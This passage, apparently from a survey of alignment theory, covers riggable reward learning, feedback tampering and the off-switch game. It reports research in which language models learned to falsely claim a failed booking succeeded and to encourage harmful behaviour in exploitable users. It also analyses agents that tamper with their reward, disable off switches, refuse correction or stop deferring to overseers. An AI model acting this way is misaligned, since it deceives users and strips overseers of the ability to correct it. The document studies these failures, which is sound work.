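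The result is algebraic and provides little assurance of safety. Neither parent recommended a reward function that counts medicine against the child. The chess agent also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, in which the outcome of the toss after a swap and the outcome without one are two independent facts. This equivalent behaves the same way, so it too makes the swap and tries to lose. Even an assistant that finds out what the user wants and does the opposite is uninfluenceable, as is one that never updates. Uninfluenceability rules out a conflict between learning and acting, but the designer still has to choose the right thing for the agent to learn.

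### Learning what a parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what is there. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put that in. We can instead tell it to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put in its own message, but that message is not evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

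In the general version, the designer picks a default policy π₀, which the agent need not follow. The probability of each reward function in an environment μ is then

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and what the original learning process would have concluded from them. It can act freely to learn about the world, but its actions can't change what that process would have concluded under the default policy.

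Armstrong and colleagues compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one in a small grid world. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 under R_B, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is one square south. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent believes the first parent it asks, and until then it assigns each reward function a probability of one half. The default policy is to go straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent tries to maximize the reward function she would name. Armstrong and colleagues also treat her answer as correct when scoring both agents. They trained the agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

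| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Value by its own formula | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
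| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its credence in R_B reaches 1 only if she says it. It therefore spends four extra turns asking her. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

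The second setting produces the opposite fault. The agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and that it could then earn at most 0.7 after the trip to the father and back. If it never asks, it keeps its credence of one half in R_B and can count the money as worth 5, so it avoids asking. Under the reward function that the answer would have established, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the turn.

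The third process is unriggable. The standard agent does ask a real question here, but it chooses the nearer parent because that saves two turns. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, the agent picks up the wrong object and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard. This lowers its average to 2.45, although by its own formula it does better than the counterfactual agent. The two agents do equally well only in the last setting, where the process is uninfluenceable.

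These experiments confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the faulty policies that the theory predicts. They provide less evidence about the remedy, because the counterfactual agent aims to follow the mother's answer and is also scored against it. If the father were the better judge, the same agent would reliably follow the wrong parent's answer.

The remedy also has drawbacks, several of which Everitt and colleagues describe in their study of reward tampering. The agent needs a causal model good enough to predict what people would have said in a situation that never occurred, and the prediction can take a lot of computation. The agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. It has no reason to distort the user's answer, but it still has a reason to get the answer quickly, and might interrogate her against her will to do so.

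A Bayesian agent that treats the user's feedback only as evidence about a fixed reward function avoids the hypothetical question, but it relies on the designer's assumption about how feedback relates to what the user wants. The usual assumption, noisy rationality, doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the agent wrongly judges a genuine correction to be uninformative, it will ignore the correction.

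Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic fix. After each action, the agent adds a correction to its reward function that cancels any shift it could have expected from that action. If the travel assistant asks a leading question that always yields "price", the correction cancels the effect of the answer, as it should, and leaves the original average of R_cheap and R_fast.

But if the question yields "price" only nine times in ten, the corrected reward function after the rare answer "speed" is 1.45 × R_fast − 0.45 × R_cheap, so the assistant would count a high fare as a benefit. The repair makes the process unriggable but can leave the agent with a reward function outside the range of what the user might plausibly want.

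### Feedback tampering

Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when an agent improperly influences how people train or update its reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and discovers that it can write an update itself. In their grid world, the agent can step on squares that change how much reward it gets for rocks and for diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both values to +1 and collects everything, although the user wants only diamonds.

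Reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the source of reward is outside the agent's environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for a general-purpose AI system, because the computer that stores its rewards is part of the world it acts in.

An agent may also be able to influence the people who give it feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people express preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They showed people the quantities a preference model depends on, trained them to follow a particular model, or reworded the question. Each method had a significant effect for at least one preference model. They wanted feedback that fits the learner's assumptions because it gives a better estimate of the reward function. But an agent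 that chooses its own questions could use the same methods to get whichever answer is easiest to satisfy.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports manipulation in language models trained on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

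In a setting modelled on therapy, even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage such behaviour in them, while behaving properly with the rest. This shows that a model can learn through training to find an exploitable minority without being told to look for one. Further safety training and filtering by other language models helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. Language models played all the users, so the results do not show how often real people would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour.

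Everitt and Hutter suggest a partial defence called decoupled feedback, in which the agent receives feedback about situations other than its current one, so that the learner can check reports from different sources against each other. They imagine a city run by an AI system that learns from residents' online votes and discovers that it can vote for its own actions. If each vote concerns only the present state of the city, the learner can hardly tell approval from fraud. Feedback about other states might expose the fraud, though Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent that feeds the learner corrupted data for long enough may still mislead it.

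Cross-checking helps less if every piece of feedback is honest. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. They first trained a model so that roughly half its responses to prompts containing the words "can you" were good and mentioned AI, while the rest were worse and did not mention AI. The language model GPT-4.1 then stood in for human judges and ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness.

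In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human judges produced a similar pattern. When the content was otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the response that didn't mention AI. But a comparison records only which response is better, not why. The reward model, which is trained to predict the judges' choices, learned to score responses higher when they mentioned AI, and RLHF raised the share of responses that did so from 19% to 100%.

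The bias also grew when Hahm and colleagues used independent reward models that penalized the keyword to pick the best of up to 16 responses. The responses that mentioned AI were better, so even an unbiased judge chose them. Two methods for building more robust reward models limited the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of responses, but response quality improved much less. When Hahm and colleagues removed the difference in quality, the bias stopped growing.

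RLHF is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because a model that writes different responses will cause people to train a different reward model. That doesn't mean this model was trying to rig anything. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built in the link between quality and the keyword, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### Clean learning against correction

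Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. People decide whether to intervene by looking at what the agent does, so the agent's behaviour affects what they change. This is a serious difficulty for any attempt to avoid these problems by requiring uninfluenceable learning.

Suppose the designers of the grid world learn that the mother misunderstood the question, and tell the agent to consult the father instead. A counterfactual agent that still acts on the answer she would have given has no reason to comply. If the learning process allows the designers to change the rule, the agent will comply, but it also gains a reason to provoke the changes that suit it and prevent the others.

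To avoid the dilemma, the designers would have to get the rule right before they switch the agent on. They would need to define precisely what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, which Armstrong and colleagues regard as a hard problem in itself.

They would also need a fact for the agent to discover, and people's wishes may not provide one. Carroll and colleagues describe a user named Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up content with her unhealthy diet. Her later feedback accurately reports her preferences, but the assistant has changed those preferences. A counterfactual rule could use what Alice would have wanted without the assistant. That would exclude the effects of the manipulation, but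 also any change of mind that followed good advice from the assistant.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to modify. The travel example shows how a designer might judge such a process. If the assistant's phrasing could raise the chance of the answer "price" only from 0.45 to 0.5, slanting the question would gain it 0.2 points, and a half-point penalty for leading questions would deter it. To calculate this, the designer must know every way the assistant could influence the user, which becomes less realistic as the assistant becomes more capable.

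Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans naively with respect to changes in that process, so it has no reason to prevent people from replacing it. If the learning goes wrong, people can switch to a process that returns the reward function they have currently installed. The proposal relies on the same assumptions as naive planning. It also gives the agent no reason to help with the correction, for example by telling its designers about a fault in its learning process.

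## Why would uncertainty about reward make an agent defer to a human?

An agent that averages over reward functions may have a reason to welcome correction, rather than just tolerate it as a naive planner does, if the person correcting it knows more about the right reward function than it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this possibility in a model with a single decision.

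A robot is considering one action, and a human can switch the robot off. Let U be what the action is worth to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, because it is unsure of her reward function. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- Act: it carries out the action without letting her intervene, for a payoff of U.
- Switch off: it shuts itself down, for a payoff of 0.
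- Defer: it proposes the action and waits. The payoff is U if she lets the action go ahead and 0 if she switches the robot off.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more.

### The theorem and the hotel

Deferring to a rational human pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which we can write as max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so

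E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is therefore at least as good in expectation as either acting or switching off. Its advantage over acting is P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the expected harm that her veto prevents. Its advantage over switching off is P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both quantities are positive, so deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

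Neth retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a personal assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about its value to her is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. She refuses with probability 0.4, which is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because asking avoids a 40% chance of a bad booking with an average harm of 20.

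The gain from deferring shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If his belief runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. If he is certain that Alice would like the hotel, deferring gains nothing, and any chance that she would refuse by mistake makes deferring worse than booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with bell-shaped beliefs. The incentive to defer grows with the spread of the belief and falls as its average moves away from zero. When the average is zero, the incentive is about 0.4 times the belief's standard deviation.

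The switch has this value only because Alice's decision depends on U. Suppose a faulty switch let the booking through 60% of the time, regardless of the booking's value to her. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob could expect from disabling the switch and booking. An agent that models its overseer's interventions as random has no reason to keep the switch working, however unsure it is of its goals.

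### Deference as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem on the value of free evidence. Let V(a | e) be the expected return of option a once the agent has seen evidence e. The theorem is then

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ V(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × V(a | e).

The left side is the expected value when the agent waits for the evidence and picks the best option for each result. The right side is the expected value when it picks one option now and keeps it whatever the evidence would have been. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the inequality holds because an average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. In the travel example, the left side is 7.8, from asking a user whose answer is reliable, and the right side is 4.5, from booking the night coach without asking.

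The off-switch theorem follows when the options are acting and switching off, and the evidence is whether the human approves. The left side becomes P(U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0], because switching off is best after a refusal and has value 0. The right side becomes max(E[U], 0).

Skyrms gives a geometric version of the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, which we can apply to the travel table. If we plot each policy's expected return against the assistant's credence in R_cheap, we get a straight line for each policy. An assistant that always picks the best policy follows the upper edge of these lines. The edge starts at 6 on the flight's line, falls to 4 at a credence of 1/3, and then rises to 10, first along the ordinary train's line and then along the night coach's. Evidence moves the credence up or down but leaves its average at 0.45. Because the edge bends upwards, the average of its heights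 at the later credences is at least its height at 0.45. The gain from asking is zero if the same policy is best whatever the answer.

Frank Ramsey drew such a curve in an unpublished manuscript of the 1920s. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Hosiasson published another forerunner of the theorem in 1931, before Good's 1967 proof.

Deferring to a human lets an agent learn about the reward in a limited way. Suppose the travel assistant has reserved the ordinary train, C, and proposes to switch to the night coach, A, unless the user objects. The switch gains 4 points under R_cheap and loses 3 under R_fast, an average gain of 0.15, so the assistant would make it if it could not ask. If the user can object, she vetoes the switch under R_fast, and the average gain rises to 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, for a total of 6.15. The total would be 7.8 if she told the assistant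 what she cares about, because it could then book the flight when she is in a hurry, whereas a veto leaves her on the ordinary train.

As Neth points out, an agent that learns Alice's answer can still do as it likes, whereas one that has deferred must do what she decides. This difference doesn't matter if she never errs, because obeying her is then always best. If she might err, Good's theorem still gives the agent a reason to listen to her, but no longer guarantees that it will obey.

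### What the argument takes for granted

The main assumptions of Good's proof are that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update by conditionalisation (Bayes' rule), and that the information is free.

Information is free if getting it changes neither the available options nor their value. Skyrms gives an example of information that is not free, taken from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Neth notes that asking Alice about the hotel would also not be free if it changed her preferences.

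Delay is a more ordinary reason not to ask. In the first hotel example, Rob asks unless waiting would reduce the reward by more than 8, but in the second it books without asking if waiting would reduce the reward by just over 0.5.

The second assumption is that the agent expects to respond correctly to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure that his captor will make him update on the opposite of whatever he learns, which gives him good reason to refuse evidence. Even without being sure, Rob would do better to book at once than to ask Alice if it thought there was more than about a 31% chance that it would draw the wrong conclusion from her answer and do the reverse of what she wanted.

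Neth argues that advanced systems will have such doubts. Exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and real machines will at best approximate it. A system that understands that it is a physical object will also allow for faults in its own updating. Neth has shown elsewhere that any non-zero probability of failing to conditionalise makes it best to refuse free information in some decisions. This result removes the guarantee of deference but doesn't establish how often an agent would refuse. If the probability of failure is small, the agent will refuse only in decisions where the evidence was worth little anyway, such as the second hotel booking. Neth replies that even one refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

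### Agents that refuse a free answer

The remaining assumption, that the agent maximises expected utility, hardly matters in the original game. For every possible value of U, deferring to a perfectly rational human yields at least as much utility as acting or switching off. Any decision rule that respects this ranks deferring at least as high as the alternatives. Minimax regret favours deferring because it never leaves any regret. Maximin ranks deferring and switching off equally, because the worst-case utility of both is 0. In the hotel example, it ranks both above acting, whose utility could be as low as −40.

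The choice rule matters when the answer leaves some doubt about which option is best. According to Neth, an agent may then refuse free information if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or has no precise probabilities.

The best-known theory of the first kind is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts from an option's worst return and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses r(p) = p², which shrinks every uncertain gain, and constructs a choice between two lotteries in which a cautious agent refuses a free experiment.

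Under the same function, the travel assistant chooses not to ask the user a question. Suppose the user's answer is right 60% of the time, whichever reward function is correct. She then says "price" with probability 0.49 and "speed" with probability 0.51.

| Agent | Choice without asking | Choice after "price" | Choice after "speed" | Value without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
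| Expected reward | A | A | C | 4.5 | 4.77 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | C | C | D | 3.61 | 3.49 |

If the risk-weighted assistant doesn't ask, it books the ordinary train, which it values at 3 + 0.45² × 3 = 3.61. If it asks, it keeps the ordinary train after "price" and changes to the express after "speed". Its return is then 6 with probability 0.27, 3.5 with probability 0.51 and 3 with probability 0.22. The assistant's rule values this at 3 + 0.78² × 0.5 + 0.27² × 2.5 = 3.49. It would therefore give up about 0.12 points to avoid a question that carries no penalty and from which the averaging agent gains 0.27.

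Ye credits the economist Peter Wakker with diagnosing this as a violation of independence. Before the user answers, the assistant would rather book the ordinary train whatever she says than follow a plan that differs only in booking the express if she says "speed". Once she has said "speed", however, it prefers the express, so asking her commits it to the plan it ranked lower.

Some philosophers defend such refusals. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that it can be rational to decide without looking for more evidence when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gain from accurate evidence. In the travel example, the evidence is misleading if the user cares about price but says "speed", which has a probability of 0.18. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence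 can be commendable even for someone who cares only about the accuracy of their beliefs.

### When the agent cannot say how reliable the human is

An agent without precise probabilities may have a different reason not to ask a human. Suppose an action pays 3 under one reward function and −1 under another, each with probability 1/2, while doing nothing pays 0. A human will tell the agent whether to go ahead. Her answer is right with probability q, but the agent knows only that q is between 0 and 1. It judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over all these values of q, a rule decision theorists call gamma-maximin. Unlike maximin, gamma-maximin uses the probabilities of the reward functions when the agent has them.

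Before asking, the agent expects ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 from acting, whatever q is. If it asks and she says "go ahead", the probability that the action is good becomes q, so the expected payoff of acting is 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 3. If she says "stop", the expected payoff is 3 − 4q, which has the same range. After either answer, the lowest expected payoff of acting is −1, which is worse than the 0 from doing nothing, so the agent does nothing.

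An agent that foresees this does not ask, because it gets 1 by acting without asking and expects 0 from asking. It would give up any amount of reward less than 1 to avoid hearing the answer. Bradley and Steele obtain the same numbers from a bet on the colour of a marble, where learning which urn the marble comes from turns a definite probability of one half into a range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation.

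An averaging agent whose credences over q average one half would learn nothing useful from her answer either. It would go ahead whether she said "stop" or "go ahead", for an expected payoff of 1. But it has no reason to give up reward to avoid the question, so the willingness to do that comes from the choice rule.

Resolute planning removes the aversion to asking but does not produce deference. The agent would now compare complete plans before it asks:

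| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then act whatever she says | 1 | **1** |
| Ask, then do what she says | 2q − ½ | −½ |
| Ask, then do the opposite | 1½ − 2q | −½ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent is now willing to ask the human, but its best plan is to act whatever she answers. It would obey her only if it knew that she was right more than three times in four, since 2q − ½ exceeds 1 only when q is above ¾. The risk-weighted travel assistant behaves similarly. If it plans resolutely, it is willing to ask the user, but it books the ordinary train whatever she says.

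Ye also proves that, in general, more evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand, even if its preferences violate independence. Evidence adds plans that depend on what the agent learns, and the agent can still follow any of its old plans by ignoring the evidence. But an agent with a working off switch can't ignore a human's decision to turn it off, so the result supports listening to people but doesn't support leaving the decision to them.

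Bradley and Steele keep imprecise probabilities but change the choice rule. Their preferred rule permits an option unless some other option beats it under every probability assignment the agent considers possible. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it may permit the agent to do so. That may be enough for a theory of rational choice, but a designer who wants the agent to ask a human would need to add something that makes it do so.

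Good's theorem can fail even for an agent with precise probabilities, if it follows evidential decision theory. This theory values an act by the results the agent would expect if it learned that it had performed the act, even if the act does not cause them. Skyrms's example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. Suppose she also offers to let the agent look inside before choosing. An agent that follows evidential decision theory knows that, once it has looked, it will take both whatever it sees. Taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so the agent refuses to look.

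### Reflecting on what one values

The evidence so far has come from another person, but an agent that is unsure what to value could also think harder about its options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for such reflection, which they call value refinement. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They expect to fight over it or divide it, until they notice that it can be divided in different ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have all of the part they want.

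In the version for a single agent, the agent takes its best option, A, and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, worth u₁ and u₂. If it chose A without the distinction, it would end up with the first way with probability q. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's present value for A equals the value it expects A to have after reflection, which is the expectation of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂.
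- The agent thinks it possible that u₁ and u₂ differ.
- Both ways of carrying out A have some probability.
- Reflection costs nothing.

Under these conditions, the expected value of the agent's best option after reflection is strictly higher than the present value of A, because the larger of two different numbers exceeds any average that gives some weight to both.

For example, the travel assistant values the night coach at 4.5. Suppose it realises that there are two night coaches and that it was equally likely to book either. It expects to find, on reflection, that one is worth 5.5 and the other 3.5. Even if it doesn't know in advance which is better, it can reflect, book the better one and gain a point.

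Good's theorem guarantees only that evidence does no harm, whereas this theorem shows a gain. The difference comes from assuming that the agent can choose between the finer options. If the travel site sold one ticket and assigned passengers to a coach at random, the assistant would gain nothing from knowing which coach was better. The first condition, which resembles the requirement that a learning process be unriggable, excludes an agent that expects reflection to make it value A more.

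Suppose each round of reflection uses up a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink towards zero. London and Mohseni show that the agent should then continue as long as it expects to gain at least that amount from the next round. They also consider an agent with two conflicting values and no agreed way to weigh them, such as an assistant that refuses to put R_cheap and R_fast on a common scale. Reflection may reveal an option that is better by both values, so the agent no longer needs weights. They prove only that this has a positive probability, and they assume that the agent's beliefs already allow for such an option, so the theorem provides little reassurance beyond the assumption.

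The results for two parties need stronger assumptions. In bargaining, both sides expect to gain if they might turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the expected total payoff of the best equilibrium rises above zero if refinement can break that opposition. The theorem rules out only perfectly opposed changes in the two players' payoffs, but its proof assumes the changes are not negatively correlated at all. Both results also assume the parties share beliefs about what reflection might reveal.

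An uncertain agent has a reason to pause and reflect, but not necessarily a reason to defer to a human. If Rob could work out from Alice's old bookings whether she would like the hotel, it could get all 18 points without giving her a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

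## When does an agent that averages stop deferring?

An agent that follows the expected-reward rule defers only while it expects the human's decision to be better than its own. The off-switch theorem guarantees this by assuming that the human never errs and that the agent has sound beliefs about her reward function. If either assumption fails, or if the agent can learn what it needs in some other way, it may act without her.

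### How many mistakes the agent will tolerate

Suppose again that Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Neth adds a small probability e that her signal is misleading, so that she refuses a hotel she would like or approves one she would dislike. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Alice would like the hotel with probability 0.9, and it is then worth 45 on average. Otherwise it is worth −5 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

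0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob defers only if e is below about 1.2%. In the first hotel example, where the range was −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26e and booking is worth 10, so the limit rises to about 31%.

Suppose e is 2% and Alice refuses. Rob then thinks there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. But a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob is willing to hear her answer, but would book whatever she said.

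Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They treat a human who errs as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and L the probability that it is bad times its average harm. If she wrongly refuses with probability e₁ and wrongly approves with probability e₂, deferring beats acting when

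L × (1 − e₂) > G × e₁.

The left side is the harm that Alice's vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost to her mistaken vetoes. In the hotel example L is 0.5 and G is 40.5, so a given rate of wrongful refusals matters 81 times as much as the same rate of wrongful approvals. If Alice never refused a hotel she would like, Rob would defer even if she approved nine in ten of those she would dislike. But if she wrongly refused more than about one good hotel in 80, Rob would stop asking her. When an agent is confident that its choice is good, wrongful refusals therefore weaken its reason to defer more than wrongful approvals at the same rate do.

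The 1.2% limit applies if Alice errs as often about important bookings as about trivial ones. If she is noisily rational, most of her mistakes concern hotels that make little difference to her, and Rob would defer even if she erred nearly 8% of the time overall. The limit is also higher for close decisions. When the travel assistant proposes to replace the ordinary train with the night coach, the possible gain and loss almost balance, so the assistant would defer to a user who was wrong up to 48% of the time.

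Whether the agent defers thus depends on its prior. Neth sees this as a serious weakness. Reward uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a correct reward function, but a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. In an example from Russell, an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident that people would accept this and suspects that their answer might mislead it, it goes ahead without asking. Designers could try to make the system ignore the possibility of misleading signals, but it would then misunderstand people and perform badly at many tasks.

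In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add learning to the model through a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player. The human sends her preferences between options. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to act or leave the decision to her. If she is rational, the robot always remains under her supervision. If she is only boundedly rational, meaning rational within the limits of her abilities, the robot remains under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function.

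A point prediction, which is a single best estimate of each option's value, does not meet this condition. In the inequality above, L is zero if Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 40, so any chance of a wrongful refusal makes deferring worse than booking. Benavoli and colleagues note that standard neural networks make point predictions. They regard Wängberg and colleagues' earlier game as more rigorous than the original but artificial, because its irrational human minimises her own utility and its robot never learns her preferences. Their own condition is necessary but not sufficient, because in Neth's example Rob models its uncertainty and still stops deferring once Alice's error rate exceeds 1.2%.

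### When the human knows less than the agent

Deference can also fail when the human is perfectly rational but lacks information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

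| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, and she approves only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

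The problem disappears if either the human or the assistant knows everything relevant that the other knows, because that one can then make every decision. If it is the human, the assistant can always defer, and if it is the assistant, it never needs to. Garber and colleagues found that an assistant can defer less, rather than more, as the human learns more.

In the second example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. When she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant asks about both types and the expected payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs type A without asking. Her extra information makes it possible to run the code in every case except the worst one, type B on version 1.0, which would lose 5 points. To achieve this, the assistant has to run type A itself and ask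 her only about type B.

Letting the assistant send messages can also make it defer less. If it could report everything it had observed, the human could safely make every decision. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can change the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, even when it reduces deference.

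In these examples, the assistant makes a single decision, knows the payoffs and can ask the user without penalty. When it runs the code without asking, the user is better off on average, so not deferring is not in itself a fault. Not deferring becomes dangerous if the assistant is wrong about the payoffs, because nobody checks the code it runs on its own.

### Obedience, performance and missing features

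In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that receive a series of orders, and argued that blind obedience is not the right goal. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident.

In one model, a human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Obedience is the probability that it does, and performance is its expected reward minus that of a robot that follows every order. The best robot averages over the reward functions, weighting each by its current credence. On average it never does worse than a blindly obedient robot, and it obeys every order only if the human is rational. As it learns, it comes closer to following only optimal orders. The worse the human's judgement, the more the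 robot eventually gains by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

The robot's falling obedience is a benefit here if its model is correct. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that were wrong about which features (quantities such as price or journey time) the human cared about. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with the correct list, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient ones.

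Suppose the travel user orders the express train, D, because it is the only option without a change. The assistant considers only price and speed. Whatever credence it gives R_cheap, some other policy has an expected return of at least 4, compared with 3.5 for D, so it will treat her order as a mistake no matter how often she repeats it.

Milli and colleagues suggest including more features than seem necessary and testing for missing ones. The test uses a robot that adopts the reward function under which the human's orders are most probable, ignoring its prior credences. After only one order, such a robot will follow that order if it is the best choice under at least one reward function the robot considers. The designers can therefore have the robot obey every order at first and check, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would recommend it. The order for the express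 train would fail this check. If many orders fail, a feature is probably missing and the robot should continue to obey.

In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved performance when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. This type of robot also behaves the same even if it misjudges how noisy the human's choices are, whereas the averaging robot may not. The averaging robot is optimal when its model is right but less robust when the model is wrong.

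### Errors in the agent's own reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that averages correctly over candidate reward functions that a programmer wrote incorrectly. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

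A programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus in one robot in ten. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in these cases lowers the expected total by 2.5. No case yields more than 2, so the expected total is negative whatever strategy the human follows.

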